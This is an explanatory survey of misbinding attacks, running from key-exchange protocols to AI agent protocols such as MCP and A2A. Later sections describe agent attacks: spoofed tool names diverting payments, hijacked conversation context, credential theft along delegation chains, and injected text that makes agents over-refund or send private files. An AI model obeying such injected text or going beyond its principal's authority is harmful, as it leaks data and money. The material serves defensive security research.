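Permanent identifiers reduce privacy, because an eavesdropper can use them to recognise a device from one connection to the next. Housley and colleagues also mention a partial remedy using an existing TLS feature. The client can name the server it is trying to reach in its opening message, and a server that finds another server's name there closes the connection.

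Drucker and Gueron also recommended using external PSKs in TLS only together with a server certificate. Alice's client would then receive Alice's certificate when it expected Bob's. The signature sent with a TLS certificate also covers a text that includes the word "client" or "server", so a signature made in one role is invalid in the other. The main specification still allows a session to use either a PSK or a certificate, but not both. An extension allows both, and the IETF published a revised version in July 2026 as *TLS 1.3 Extension for Using Certificates with an External Pre-Shared Key* (Housley, 2026).

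## What has to be bound to what for these attacks to fail?

Most of the repairs so far add a name to something the parties check. In a signed key exchange, security depends on whose name is added and what protects it. Krawczyk poses a puzzle with four nearly identical exchanges, only two of which are secure. In all four, each party signs both Diffie-Hellman numbers, but the exchanges differ in where a name appears.

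| The signature covers | The MAC covers | Stops misbinding? |
|---|---|---|
| both numbers and the recipient's name | (no MAC) | yes (the ISO protocol) |
| both numbers and the signer's name | (no MAC) | no |
| both numbers | the sender's name | yes (SIGMA) |
| both numbers and the signer's name | the signature | no |

### Signing the recipient's name

With the same toy numbers as before, the ISO protocol runs like this:

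1. Alice sends Bob her name and 8.
2. Bob sends Alice his name, 19, and his signature on 8, 19 and "Alice".
3. Alice sends Bob her signature on 19, 8 and "Bob".

Mallory wants Bob to record the session as hers. Bob takes his peer's name from message 1, so she has to change "Alice" to "Mallory" there. Bob then signs 8, 19 and "Mallory". Alice looks for her name in the signed text, doesn't find it, and stops at message 2. Mallory can't correct the name without Bob's signing key. If she leaves message 1 unchanged and puts her own signature into message 3, Bob rejects it because he expects Alice's.

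If each party signed their own name instead, Bob's signature would cover 8, 19 and "Bob", and Alice would accept it regardless of whom Bob thought he was talking to. Mallory could then sign 19, 8 and "Mallory" in message 3, and the original attack would succeed. Alice already knows from the verification key that Bob signed. She also needs to know whom Bob believes he is signing for, and she can learn that only if his signature covers the recipient's name.

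Krawczyk reports a proof that, within its model, anyone who could break the ISO protocol could also break either Diffie-Hellman or the signature scheme. Removing any element of the protocol makes it insecure.

### A tag on the sender's name

SIGMA, short for "sign and MAC", uses signatures to protect the numbers and a MAC to tie the names to the key. Alice and Bob use their shared value, 2, to derive a session key for their later traffic and a separate key, Km, for the MAC. Neither key reveals anything about the other.

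1. Alice sends Bob 8.
2. Bob sends Alice 19, his name, his signature on (8, 19), and the tag M_Km("Bob").
3. Alice sends Bob her name, her signature on (19, 8), and the tag M_Km("Alice").

Without the tags, this exchange is the same as the "badly authenticated" one. Mallory can still let the first two messages through and put her own name and signature into the third. But she also needs the tag M_Km("Mallory"), which she can't compute because she doesn't know the shared value. Alice's tag is valid only for "Alice", so Bob rejects message 3.

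Mallory doesn't gain anything by registering Alice's public key under the name "Mallory" either. Alice's signature would pass as Mallory's, but the tag would still be for "Alice". SIGMA and the ISO protocol are therefore safe even if the certification authority never checks that applicants hold the private key. In the MAC version of STS, the tag covered the signature rather than the name. Mallory's made-to-fit key defeats that version even if each party also signs their own name, which is why the last exchange in the table fails.

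As before, each signature also has to cover a fresh value from the other party. Otherwise an attacker who once learned the secret exponent behind Alice's number could replay that number and its signature to anyone and impersonate her without her signing key.

### Why SIGMA suits parties who hide their names

Krawczyk proposed SIGMA to the standards group working on Photuris. The group wanted the option of hiding the parties' names. For example, the owner of a phone may not want eavesdroppers to track it, and a server that gives its name to every caller lets anyone find out who is using its internet address.

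The ISO protocol requires each party to know the other's name before signing, so neither can check who the other is without first giving their own name. In SIGMA, each party vouches only for their own name, so Bob can answer a caller who has sent only a number, and Alice can verify Bob before she identifies herself.

To hide the names, the parties encrypt everything they send after the exchanged numbers under a third derived key, so an eavesdropper learns neither name. An active attacker can still learn Bob's name by starting an exchange with him, but can't learn Alice's by posing as Bob, because Alice stops when Bob's signature is missing. Another version of SIGMA, with four messages, protects Bob's name from active attackers instead of Alice's. No protocol can protect both names from active attackers, because one party has to reveal its name before the other has proved who it is.

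Another privacy difference is that a run of the ISO protocol leaves Alice with Bob's signature on her name, which she can show to others as proof that they communicated. SIGMA largely avoids leaving such evidence. Some people may want the evidence, but Krawczyk thinks individual applications should provide it, and only when the signer understands the consequences.

### Putting the meaning into the message

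The most basic rule in *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols* (Abadi and Needham, 1994) is that "every message should say what it means". A recipient should be able to interpret a message from its content alone, and a designer should be able to write that content as a plain English sentence. One consequence is the rule that if a principal's identity is essential to a message's meaning, it is prudent to name the principal explicitly in the message.

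They illustrate the rule about names with a protocol by Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco. Alice chooses a key, signs it together with the time, encrypts the result for Bob and sends it to him. She means roughly "at this time, Alice says that this key is good for communication between Alice and Bob". But the part she signs doesn't include Bob's name. Bob can remove the outer encryption, encrypt the signed part for Carol and pass himself off as Alice until the time stamp expires. Carol may then use the key to send secrets meant for Alice, and Bob can read them. Adding the names to the signed part prevents this.

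In a protocol by Thomas Woo and Simon Lam, a name is missing from the server's reply. Bob wants to know whether Alice is present, so he sends her a random number. She encrypts it under a key that she shares with a trusted server. Bob forwards the result to the server, which decrypts it and returns the number to Bob under a key that it shares with him. If the number is right, Bob concludes that Alice answered. Carol, who also has an account with the server, can impersonate Alice by opening two sessions with Bob at once, one in Alice's name and one in her own. She encrypts the number meant for Alice under her own key and returns it in her own session. The server decrypts it as usual and sends the number back, and Bob takes this as proof that Alice is there. The server can prevent this by including Alice's name in its reply when it has used Alice's key.

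Abadi and Needham say that their principles are neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct protocol, though following them would have prevented many published errors. Krawczyk's four exchanges bear out both halves of this caveat. Signing one's own name puts a principal's name into the message, but it doesn't stop misbinding. And the ISO protocol is secure although the signed text leaves out the signer's name, which the recipient can infer from the verification key. (Abadi and Needham allow for such inferences and object only when the recipient can't make them.)

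### What exactly should the parties agree on?

Researchers need a definition of success to prove that a protocol works or to have a computer look for attacks. Woo and Lam supplied the usual form, the correspondence assertion, a rule that one event must have happened before another. According to *Specifying authentication using signal events in CSP* (Shaikh, Bush and Schneider, 2009), Woo and Lam's basic requirement was that when one party finishes checking another's identity, that other party must have been present and taken part.

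Researchers mark the relevant points in a run with two events:

- Commit(A, B, n) means that Alice finishes a run, apparently with Bob, and has recorded the data n.
- Running(B, A, n) means that Bob takes part in a run, apparently with Alice, and has recorded the data n.

The data might be the session key, the exchanged numbers or anything else that should match. Lowe (1997), in *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification*, arranged several such requirements in order of strength. Wilson, Asplund and Johansson, in *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement*, write them as formulas, which amount to the following:

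| Property | What must exist for every Commit(A, B, n) | An attack that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Aliveness | Running(B, X, m), for some X and m | reflection, if Bob is switched off |
| Weak agreement | Running(B, A, m), for some m | misbinding |
| Non-injective agreement | Running(B, A, n) | changing the data on the way |
| Injective agreement | Running(B, A, n), and no other Commit with the same n | replay |

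Each property in the table includes those above it, and at each step down, some protocols satisfy the weaker property but not the stronger one.

In the original misbinding attack, Alice commits to a run with Bob using key 2. Bob took part, so aliveness holds. But he recorded Mallory as his peer, so weak agreement fails, and the stronger properties fail with it. Alice and Bob still have the same key, so a test that compared only their data would miss the attack.

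Shaikh and colleagues illustrate replay with a one-message protocol in which Bob signs Alice's name and sends it to her. Mallory can record the message and send it to Alice again a week later. Bob did take part in a run with Alice, and the data match, so non-injective agreement holds. But Alice commits twice and Bob ran only once, which violates injective agreement. A fresh challenge from Alice would prevent this.

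A protocol can be safe from misbinding without providing weak agreement. In SIGMA, Alice finishes before Bob has learned her name, and Mallory may block the message that contains it. Krawczyk's consistency requirement allows this because it applies only if Bob also establishes the key. He calls the stronger guarantee "peer awareness" and treats it as optional. Without it, Alice may be left with a session that Bob never completed, but an attacker can cause much the same problem in any protocol by blocking the last message.

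Weak agreement is also too strong a requirement for an ordinary secure website, which doesn't know who its visitors are. Wilson and colleagues therefore add one-way versions of the two strongest properties, in which the browser and the server must agree on the data but the server needn't know the visitor's name. This generally doesn't allow Mallory to carry out a man-in-the-middle attack, because the data include values unique to the visitor's session. The choice of definition affects what a proof shows. For example, a formal analysis of a draft of TLS 1.3 established the one-way property without injectivity. Wilson and colleagues note that this result alone doesn't rule out replays, though it doesn't mean that they are possible.

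*Property Specification*, a chapter of the Tamarin manual, gives a simpler assertion for a single message: if Alice believes that Bob sent m, then Bob did send m beforehand. In the example with signatures, the manual adds an exception if an attacker has already obtained an honest party's private key. The manual also includes templates for Lowe's properties.

### A name left optional in TLS

Designers still leave names out. *Misbinding Raw Public Keys to Identities in TLS* (Moustafa, Sethi and Aura, 2024) examines a form of TLS in which the server sends a bare public key instead of a certificate. This saves data and code, which helps small devices, but the key alone doesn't identify its owner. The client has to look that up, either in a preinstalled list or in the domain name system (DNS), where a domain's owner can publish its key.

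They modelled the protocol in ProVerif, which, like Tamarin, searches for attacks automatically. ProVerif found that Mallory can publish an honest server's key and internet address in the records for her own domain without proving that she has the matching private key. A client that tries to reach Mallory's domain then connects to the honest server, receives the key listed in her records and accepts the signature. The client treats the honest server as Mallory's, so the attack only works on clients that would connect to her server, but mail servers and web browsers connect to untrusted servers all the time.

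Moustafa and colleagues reproduced the attack with three widely used TLS libraries. They also found a public mail server that supports bare keys and copied its address and key into the records for their own test domain. Their test client connected to the public server.

Keys installed beforehand can cause the same confusion. In one example, a hub collects readings from sensors, which it identifies by internet address. A malicious user registers a second sensor with an honest sensor's public key. An attacker on the network then redirects the hub's connection from the second sensor to the honest one, and the hub files the honest sensor's readings under the second. If two services share a key, the attacker doesn't need a false registration, because a client can't tell from the key which service it has reached.

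The TLS field in which the client names the server it wants partly remedies Selfie, and it also helps here. When Moustafa and colleagues changed the model so that the client always sent this name and the server always checked it, the attacks on the server's identity disappeared. But the standard makes both steps optional, and the public mail server accepted any name.

Their main recommendation is to make both steps mandatory with bare keys, and to do the same for the client's name where the client also authenticates itself. This will be hard to introduce on the open internet, because a client can't tell whether a server checks the name, and stricter servers may reject older clients. The parties could instead use self-signed certificates, which include a name but lose the savings that motivated bare keys. They could also check names inside the encrypted connection, as some web servers do,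 but not every application has a suitable field.

### Missing identifiers in SIM provisioning

*Security Analysis of the Consumer Remote SIM Provisioning Protocol* traces the misbinding in the SIM download protocol to identifiers missing from signed messages. The messages that the chip and the server use to authenticate each other omit the server's registered identifier. A later message, in which the server shows that it is entitled to issue profiles, omits the chip's identifier. The paper recommends adding these identifiers and having the recipients compare them with the ones they expect.

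A comparison is useful only if the recipient knows what to expect. In the basic protocol, the chip accepts any server certified by the industry's authority, and the server may accept any certified chip that presents a valid activation code. Without the protection of TLS, an attacker who compromised any one server in the world could therefore issue fake profiles to any operator's customers. The analysis recommends giving the phone the right server's identifier in advance and registering the chip's identifier when the customer orders a profile. With all these changes, the security goals in the model no longer depended on TLS, except in some cases where the attacker already had the private key of the customer's chip.

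Registering the chip has a commercial drawback, because operators like being able to hand out activation codes before they know which phone will use them.

The changes also don't show whether the customer wanted the profile. An attacker may be able to order a subscription in his own name for someone else's chip, if the operator doesn't check who has the phone. The victim may then install a profile that the attacker controls, even though the server delivered it to the chip named in the order. The analysis finds no strong solution to this, because the protocol has no reliable way to check the user's intention.

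### Pairing two devices by touch

Sethi and colleagues found the same difficulty with the user's intention in Bluetooth pairing. Suppose Alice wants to pair her phone with a display on her desk. In a common method, both devices show a six-digit code, and she confirms the pairing if the codes match. But Mallory controls the display's software and has hidden another device in the next room. Mallory gives the hidden device the name Alice expects to see in her phone's list and keeps the real display off the list. The phone and the hidden device carry out the key exchange and show the same code. Mallory forwards the code to the display, and Alice sees that it matches the one on her phone and confirms, which pairs her phone with the hidden device.

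Sethi and colleagues built this attack. On the compromised device, it took only an app that filled the screen and imitated the pairing procedure.

The repair used in SIGMA doesn't help here. If the phone and the hidden device bound their identifiers to the key, they would correctly agree on each other's identities, but Alice would still believe that the phone had paired with the display. Even if the phone showed her its peer's identifier, she would usually have nothing to compare it with. She chose the display by looking at it and touching it, and the devices can't encode that choice in a message.

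Sethi and colleagues therefore wrote a correspondence assertion that includes the user. If two devices finish pairing with the same key, and a user has physical control of at least one of them, then one of the following must be true:

- The user had intended to pair those two devices.
- The attacker controls the user.
- The attacker controls both devices.

To test this in ProVerif, they gave each device an identifier that stood for physical access to it. They used these identifiers only to compare what the user intended with what happened. The identifiers could not appear in any message or cryptographic function.

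ProVerif found five variants of the attack. In one, which Sethi and colleagues call double misbinding, two honest users each try to pair an uncompromised device with a compromised one, and the two uncompromised devices end up paired with each other. David Jia and Richard Hsu had earlier concluded that this form of Bluetooth pairing preserves the user's intention, but they defined that property slightly differently.

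A defence has to give Alice a way to check which device her phone is pairing with. The maker could print a serial number on the display, or her employer could keep a register of its equipment. The phone would then show the other device's authenticated identifier, and she would compare it with the label or the register. The devices still have to bind their identifiers to the key exchange, or Mallory could make the phone show the expected number. Sethi and colleagues favour the register because someone can counterfeit a label, but they admit that ordinary consumers seldom keep track of what they own.

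They don't expect anyone to stop using Bluetooth because of this, and they consider the harm fairly marginal compared with the benefits of encrypting the connection. The compromised display could do much of the same damage by pairing with the phone under its own identity and relaying the phone's traffic to the hidden device. With misbinding, though, the display is no longer needed once the pairing is complete, so the phone stays connected to the hidden device even if Alice unplugs or destroys the display. And if she had connected to the display to erase its memory because she suspected malware, she would erase the hidden device's memory instead.

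## Where is origin lost when agents call tools and other agents?

The protocols that connect AI agents to tools and to one another are much younger than TLS, and they omit some of the same names. These omissions affect ordinary software, so an application can misidentify the sender of a message before any model reads it.

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a standard way to connect AI applications to tools and data. The application runs an MCP client, which connects to one or more MCP servers and requests the names and descriptions of each server's tools. When the model writes a tool call, the client sends it to a server and brings back the result. The current specification dates from 28 July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), it is the fifth release, and developers download the MCP software kits more than 400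 million times a month.

Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents delegate work to agents run by other organisations, in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation took it over that June. An agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its name, skills, address and login requirements. A second agent reads the card, logs in and sends a task, but can't see how the first agent does the work. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* describes version 1.0 as the first stable specification.

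### Two tools with the same name

Two MCP servers can offer tools with the same name, and MCP has no standard way to tie a tool's name to its provider. In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in a scenario where a bank's assistant authorises payments to merchants. One server belongs to the approved payment company and the other to an attacker, whose tool has the same name and returns a plausible "approved". The attacker can't break cryptography or interfere with the network.

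The client merged the two lists of tools and then chose a server for the same payment task 100 times under each condition:

| How the client chose | Condition | Calls to the attacker, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First match in a configuration list | approved server listed first | 0 |
| First match in a configuration list | attacker listed first | 100 |
| First match in a registry folder | file names put the approved server first | 0 |
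| First match in a registry folder | file names put the attacker first | 100 |
| Best match between task and description | approved server's description has the signs of trustworthiness | 0 |
| Best match between task and description | attacker's description has them | 100 |
| Best match, with ties broken at random | identical descriptions | 52 |

Anbiaee and colleagues wrote the client and chose its selection policies, so the numbers don't measure how often commercial clients call the wrong server. Most of the results follow from the policy. A client that always takes the first match will do so 100 times out of 100, and 52 is about what a coin toss would give. But the experiment does show that a client can follow MCP and still send a payment to the wrong company.

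The client had a separate connection to each server, so it could have recorded which server provided each tool. It lost the provider's identity because it chose tools by name and description, which anyone can copy. Unlike Mallory in the classical misbinding attack, this attacker can read the payment request, so the bank also loses confidentiality.

Anbiaee and colleagues propose to include the provider in each tool's identity and to verify it with a certificate or signature, which they leave to future work. As in SIM provisioning, the client would also need to know which provider to expect. In their scenario, the user asks for the official, bank-approved tool without naming its provider, so someone would have to tell the client which provider the bank has approved.

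They used MCP version 1.25.0, from before the July revision. The main changes in that revision, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), are the removal of sessions and a closer fit with OAuth and OpenID Connect, two standards for login and permissions. Neither change settles which server a tool name refers to.

### Searching a specification for missing checks

*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing checks in version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification. It assumes that the attacker has logged in properly and obeys every rule, and that everyone uses all the optional safeguards. Any attack that is still possible exploits a flaw in the specification, so every correct implementation has that flaw.

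They worked in three stages, using language models for much of the labour and people to check the results between stages:

1. The models split the specification into 929 statements. One pass collected definitions and another collected rules containing words such as "must" or "should". A further step compared every statement with the original text.
2. From the 283 statements that describe how an interaction moves from one condition to another, they built a state machine, which is a map of the possible conditions (states) and the events that lead from one to the next (transitions). It has 37 states and 76 transitions.
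3. A model searched this map for missing checks. Each suspected attack had to follow a valid path through the map without breaking any rule, and the missing protection had to be absent from the whole specification. Three of the researchers then reviewed the attacks that passed.

The search produced 17 candidates, and the automated check accepted 16. The reviewers confirmed 11 of these, found one duplicate and rejected four because existing rules already prevented them. Without the duplicate, 11 of 15 were right, a precision of 73.3%. The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with the share of real flaws found. That score is only possible if the share is 100%, so it counts only flaws that the search itself proposed, and the number it missed is unknown.

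For comparison, Lotfi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the state machine. It suggested nine attacks, all of which failed the same checks.

| Stage of the interaction | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|
| Finding an agent | unverified claims about skills; unclear trust in the keys that sign agent cards |
| Starting a task | entry into another client's conversation |
| Carrying out the task | updates that leak after access ends; no integrity check across the pieces of a result; conflicts between simultaneous requests; unverified addresses for notifications |
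| Pausing the task | permissions that grow; loss of identity along a chain of agents; circular delegation that never finishes; no time limit on a pause |

The two that they considered most severe both concern origin.

### A conversation without an owner

An A2A agent can remember a conversation across several tasks. It stores the history under a context identifier, which the client includes when it starts a new task. The specification ties each task to the client that created it, but does not assign the conversation an owner.

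Suppose Alice's client has been negotiating a contract with a remote agent. Mallory also has an account with that agent and has learned the identifier of Alice's conversation. She sends a message with that identifier and no task identifier, which is a normal way to start a new task. The server checks only that the identifiers are consistent, then handles Mallory's request using Alice's history. Its answer may reveal what Alice has approved or disclosed. Mallory's message also becomes part of the history, so it can affect the answers to Alice's later requests.

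Mallory has logged in under her own name, and the server correctly attributes the message to her, but nothing ties the conversation to its owner. The attack depends on her learning the identifier, so one that is hard to guess and never leaks would offer some protection. But because the identifier works for anyone who knows it, it is in effect a password, and the specification doesn't treat it as one.

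Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server record who created each conversation and reject messages from anyone else, unless the owner has authorised them to take part.

### A request that loses its author

A2A identifies the parties through the connection between them. When a request passes through several agents, each one can identify its caller but not who made the original request, as with email that passes through several servers.

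The problem becomes serious when an agent asks for a password or other credential:

1. Alice gives a task to her own agent.
2. Her agent delegates part of it to an agent that Mallory controls, and logs in there under its own name.
3. Mallory's agent delegates further, to a third agent.
4. The third agent needs access to some outside service and sends back a signal that it requires authorisation.
5. The signal returns through Mallory's agent to Alice's agent, which passes it on to Alice.

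The request seems to Alice to come from her own agent. The protocol gives her no way to check which agent made it or how many agents relayed it. The organisation that issues the credential can't tell either. If Alice supplies the credential and it travels back along the chain, Mallory's agent can keep a copy and use it later for something else.

The request is not bound to the principal on whose behalf an agent makes it. Lotfi and colleagues propose that each request for authorisation include a signed token naming the original principal and every agent in the chain. They would also restrict each credential to one named service and to the agent that holds a particular private key, so that a copy would be useless to Mallory.

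A signature on an agent card proves who published the card but not that the agent has the skills it lists. An attacker can follow the protocol's rules and still advertise expertise in a field such as medical billing, receive confidential records from an agent that trusts the card, and return invented results. The proposed remedy is for a trusted third party to sign the claim about the skill.

Lotfi and colleagues modelled these three flaws in Alloy and TLA+, two languages for describing systems precisely enough for a computer to search for violations of a stated rule. With A2A's existing protections, the computer found a violation in every model. When they added the proposed protection, the rule held. They didn't use ProVerif, on the ground that its attacker controls the network, whereas theirs is an obedient participant. (Dolev and Yao's attacker is a legitimate user as well, so a tool of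 that kind could still be a useful further test.)

The researchers did not demonstrate an attack on a running system, which they list as future work. They reported the conversation flaw and the delegation flaw to A2A's maintainers, whose steering committee has responded. The researchers and maintainers are working on changes to the specification. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) list a 2 November version that still implements A2A 1.0.0, the version with the flaws.

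### When one protocol feeds another

Many systems combine these protocols. An agent may read a web page through MCP and then delegate work through A2A. In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled five agent protocols separately and then in eight combinations. They wrote 43 security requirements for the combinations, and 30 of them failed.

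In one failure, an MCP tool returns an attacker's text, and the software connecting MCP to A2A passes it to an A2A agent. That agent then gives another agent more authority than it was originally granted. Neither protocol's log contains the whole event, because MCP doesn't record the delegation and A2A doesn't record the tool result. Neither protocol's specification covers the connecting software.

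Stronger identification doesn't solve this. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), one of the five, requires agents to verify each other's identities cryptographically. But when Zheng and colleagues combined it with MCP, an agent with a verified identity could still pass on harmful text. When they combined it with A2A, verifying an agent's identity did not limit the authority it could delegate.

The 30 failures count violated requirements, most of which the researchers derived themselves, and do not estimate how many deployed systems are vulnerable. The researchers separate cases where software breaks a written rule from cases where no rule exists. In one case of the first kind, MCP says servers must sanitise tool results, yet five pieces of injected text passed through its standard software unchanged. The test shows that such text reaches the application, but not that a model would follow it.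 It is also unclear what sanitising could remove, since an instruction in an email is made of ordinary words. The tests of A2A used software from before version 1.0.

### Signed chains of delegation

Several proposals would carry the original principal's identity along the chain. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes one that works with both MCP and A2A. A person's system signs a first block that states what the agent may do, how much it may spend, how often it may delegate and when the permission expires. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block naming the next agent and its permissions, which can't be broader than the delegating agent's own.

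For example, a user's system allows an orchestrating agent to search and to send email, with a limit of $5. The orchestrating agent passes the job to a research agent but allows it only to search, with a limit of $1. The research agent sends the whole chain to an MCP search server, which verifies the signatures and checks that the chain permits a search. If the research agent tried to send an email, the mail server would reject the request. Unlike with plain A2A, the server can see from the chain whose authority the agent is using and how that authority was passed to it.

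Prakash tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. An ordinary signed web token stopped four of the six kinds. It could hardly have stopped the other two, because they broke rules specific to AIP, which limits the number of delegations and requires each agent to state a purpose. The test was also small, since it covered only six kinds of attack and repeating them didn't broaden it.

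AIP added only about 0.2 milliseconds to an MCP call and 2.35 milliseconds to a delegation. The delegation took 2.7 seconds in total, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. These measurements come from a single computer, without a real network between the agents.

Some of the protections are weaker than they sound. The spending limit applies to the amount declared in a token, and the token keeps no running total, so other software has to add up what the agent spends. Prakash recommends that tokens expire within an hour, but until then anyone who captures one can use it. Part of Lotfi and colleagues' delegation attack therefore remains possible, because they also wanted to tie each credential to the agent entitled to use it. When an agent reports that it has finished a job, its signature proves that it made the report but not that the report is true.

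### Evidence from someone other than the sender

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) starts from the problem of untrue reports. Suppose agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on an order and adds that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for it. A secure connection proves that the message came from A, and a signature proves that A made the statement, but neither proves that Alice approved the refunds.

In Ghosh's protocol, proof-carrying messages (PCM), a separate service called the signer holds all the keys and keeps a log of what each agent does. Agents can't write to this log. When agent A sends a claim to agent B, it attaches the log records that support it, and B checks them against the signer's public key. B then classes the claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on A's own report can never be classed as proven. Permissions begin with a recorded approval by a named person and can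 only narrow as agents pass them on.

The signatures were easier to design than the link between an approval and the request it supports. An agent chooses the names of its own tool calls, so it could label a harmless file read "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and present her approval as permission for a refund. PCM therefore has to connect the approval to a record of what Alice was asked, and then to the request that B received. In an early version, the message named Alice, but the protocol left B to check whether her approval covered the request. In testing, a receiver that relied on the protocol's verdict accepted an approval for $5 as support for a request for $50. Ghosh then added that check to the protocol.

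Ghosh then tested PCM on 926 messages, 712 of them lies. It rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. In all 10, the evidence was genuine but out of date, which can happen even when the message itself is new. For instance, a program passed its tests, someone changed the code, the tests failed, and the agent cited the earlier pass. Ghosh suggests that the receiver set a maximum age for evidence, and has designed a later version of PCM in which the agent must also disclose what happened after the evidence was produced.

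PCM missed two of the four targets that Ghosh had set before the test. One was to accept no lies. The other was to prove at least 99% of honest claims that had proper evidence, and it proved 76 of 78. In the other two, agents truthfully said they had contacted a website, but PCM treated the visit as failed because the site had replied that the page didn't exist.

For comparison, plain A2A accepted all 712 lies because it doesn't check claims. The best of six models of existing protocols accepted 504. It modelled AP2, a payment protocol that verifies who authorised a purchase, and 450 of the lies concerned tests, websites and files, which AP2 isn't designed to verify. Ghosh wrote the lies and built the models of the competing protocols from their specifications, so the comparison mainly shows that the protocols serve different purposes.

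PCM also shifts trust to the signer. Whoever controls the signer can fabricate any record or approval, and a careless tool operator could cause a call to be logged under the wrong name. Relying on the signer is like relying on a certification authority, except that the signer must be right about what agents did as well as who they are.

Ghosh accepts that even when the signer is honest, an agent that has followed a stranger's instruction can request anything its permissions allow. Suppose the customer is owed $120, but a sentence in an email leads agent A to request $200. Alice approved refunds of up to $200 on that order, so B finds a valid signature, a genuine approval and an amount within the limit, and pays. The log correctly names A as the sender and Alice as the approver, but has no entry for the stranger who wrote the sentence.

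## Do language models go by the label on a text or by how it reads?

In the refund example, agent A read the stranger's sentence under a correct tool label. If agent A had gone by the label, it would have treated the sentence as part of the email's contents and requested the $120 that the company owed. Experiments on real models suggest that how a text reads often influences them more than its label does.

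### The intended ranking

Developers train models to respect the ranking of system, user and tool text. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes a training method that includes cases where an instruction in lower-ranked text conflicts with a higher-ranked one. The model learns to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction weren't there. It should still follow lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with the higher-ranked ones, such as a user's request for French in a developer's translation service.

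Developers have also published rules to the same effect. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, gives tool output no authority by default. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to treat instructions in shared documents and search results as information, not as commands. So the mailbox assistant may tell the owner that an email contains an order to forward an invoice, but it shouldn't forward the invoice unless the owner wants it to.

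### Moving instructions between labels

A simple test of the ranking gives a model two conflicting instructions, one as system text and the other as user text. In *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested six models this way, with conflicts as simple as a disagreement about formatting. The models didn't reliably favour the system text. They tended to prefer certain kinds of instruction regardless of the label, and appeals to authority, expertise or majority opinion influenced them more than the labels did. Ye and colleagues report that in such studies, swapping instructions between roles often leaves the output unchanged.

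*The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang et al., 2025) examines what models learn from training on role labels. When each role always came with the same kind of task, a model could succeed by recognising the task and ignoring the label. Models also learned to treat text near the beginning as system text, because system text usually comes first. A model that relies on these shortcuts can pass tests that resemble its training data and still fail when an attacker arranges the text differently.

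But a model's output doesn't show why it obeyed the wrong text. The model may have misidentified the stranger's sentence as the owner's, or identified it as coming from a tool and followed it anyway. Ye and colleagues looked inside the models to find out which.

### Training a probe on identical text

For each token, every layer of a model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, that represents the token in its context. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies these numbers by fixed weights, adds up the results and converts the sums into probabilities. Researchers use probes to find out what information the activations contain.

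In ordinary conversations, text with a user label also reads like something a user would write, often a question or a request. A role probe trained on these conversations, with the labels as the correct answers, might learn only to recognise questions, and we could then infer little about the labels from its scores.

To avoid this, Ye and colleagues took web text that belongs to no role and placed each passage inside each of five labels (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool). A line advertising a barbecue class, for instance, appears five times with the same words, so the probe can distinguish the copies only by the label's effect on the activations. They used 1,250 sequences for each model, trained a probe at every layer, and mostly report results from the middle layers.

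For a token t with activation h_t, the probe gives five probabilities that add up to 1. The user score, P(user | h_t), is the probability that the token is inside a user label. The other roles' scores are defined the same way.

The probe's training did not reward recognizing how users write, so if text without a user label gets a high user score, its style probably affects the model's activations in much the same way as the label does.

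### One conversation with three sets of labels

Ye and colleagues first tried the probe on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct labels, the model's private reasoning averaged a reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the model's answers. So the probe worked on conversations even though it had learned only from web text.

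They then deleted all the labels. The reasoning still scored 83%, so the score did not depend on labels alone. Finally, they put the whole conversation under user labels. The reasoning scored 85% again, and its user score was only 2%.

They conclude that the model has a single internal feature for both "labelled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning". The label and the style both affect this feature, and style has the stronger effect when the two conflict.

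One conversation is weak evidence, so they sampled 200 real conversations from two public collections and tested four open models. They measured the user score of the users' own text under its correct label and again under a tool label. With the tool label, the text resembles an injected command, which reads like a user's text but arrives in tool output.

| Model | User score under a user label | User score under a tool label | Tool score under a tool label |
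|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3 | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The user score under a tool label stayed between 76 and 88%, only 3 to 12 percentage points lower than under the correct label. If the label determined the score, it would have been close to zero.

For system text, however, position matters more than style. The system score falls steadily the further a token is from the beginning, and inserting system labels later has no effect. Ye and colleagues suggest that this explains an earlier finding that long system prompts lose their priority. It also fits the positional shortcut that Wang and colleagues found.

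### Does the confusion lead to successful attacks?

To test whether a model follows commands that have a high user score, Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise web pages that each contained the same command to send a private file to an outsider. They surrounded the command with 212 different framings, some of which stated who the command came from. They measured the user score of the command alone, not of the framing or the rest of the page.

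The framings that attributed the command to the user were 24% of the total but made up all of the top 5% of user scores. Text saying that a command came from the user, which anyone can write, thus had some of the same internal effect as a label that only the application can add.

They then sampled 1,000 attempts and sorted them into groups by user score. The agent sent the file 2% of the time in the lowest-scoring group, and the rate rose almost without interruption to 70% in the highest. Since the score comes from the input, it predicts the outcome before the model starts writing.

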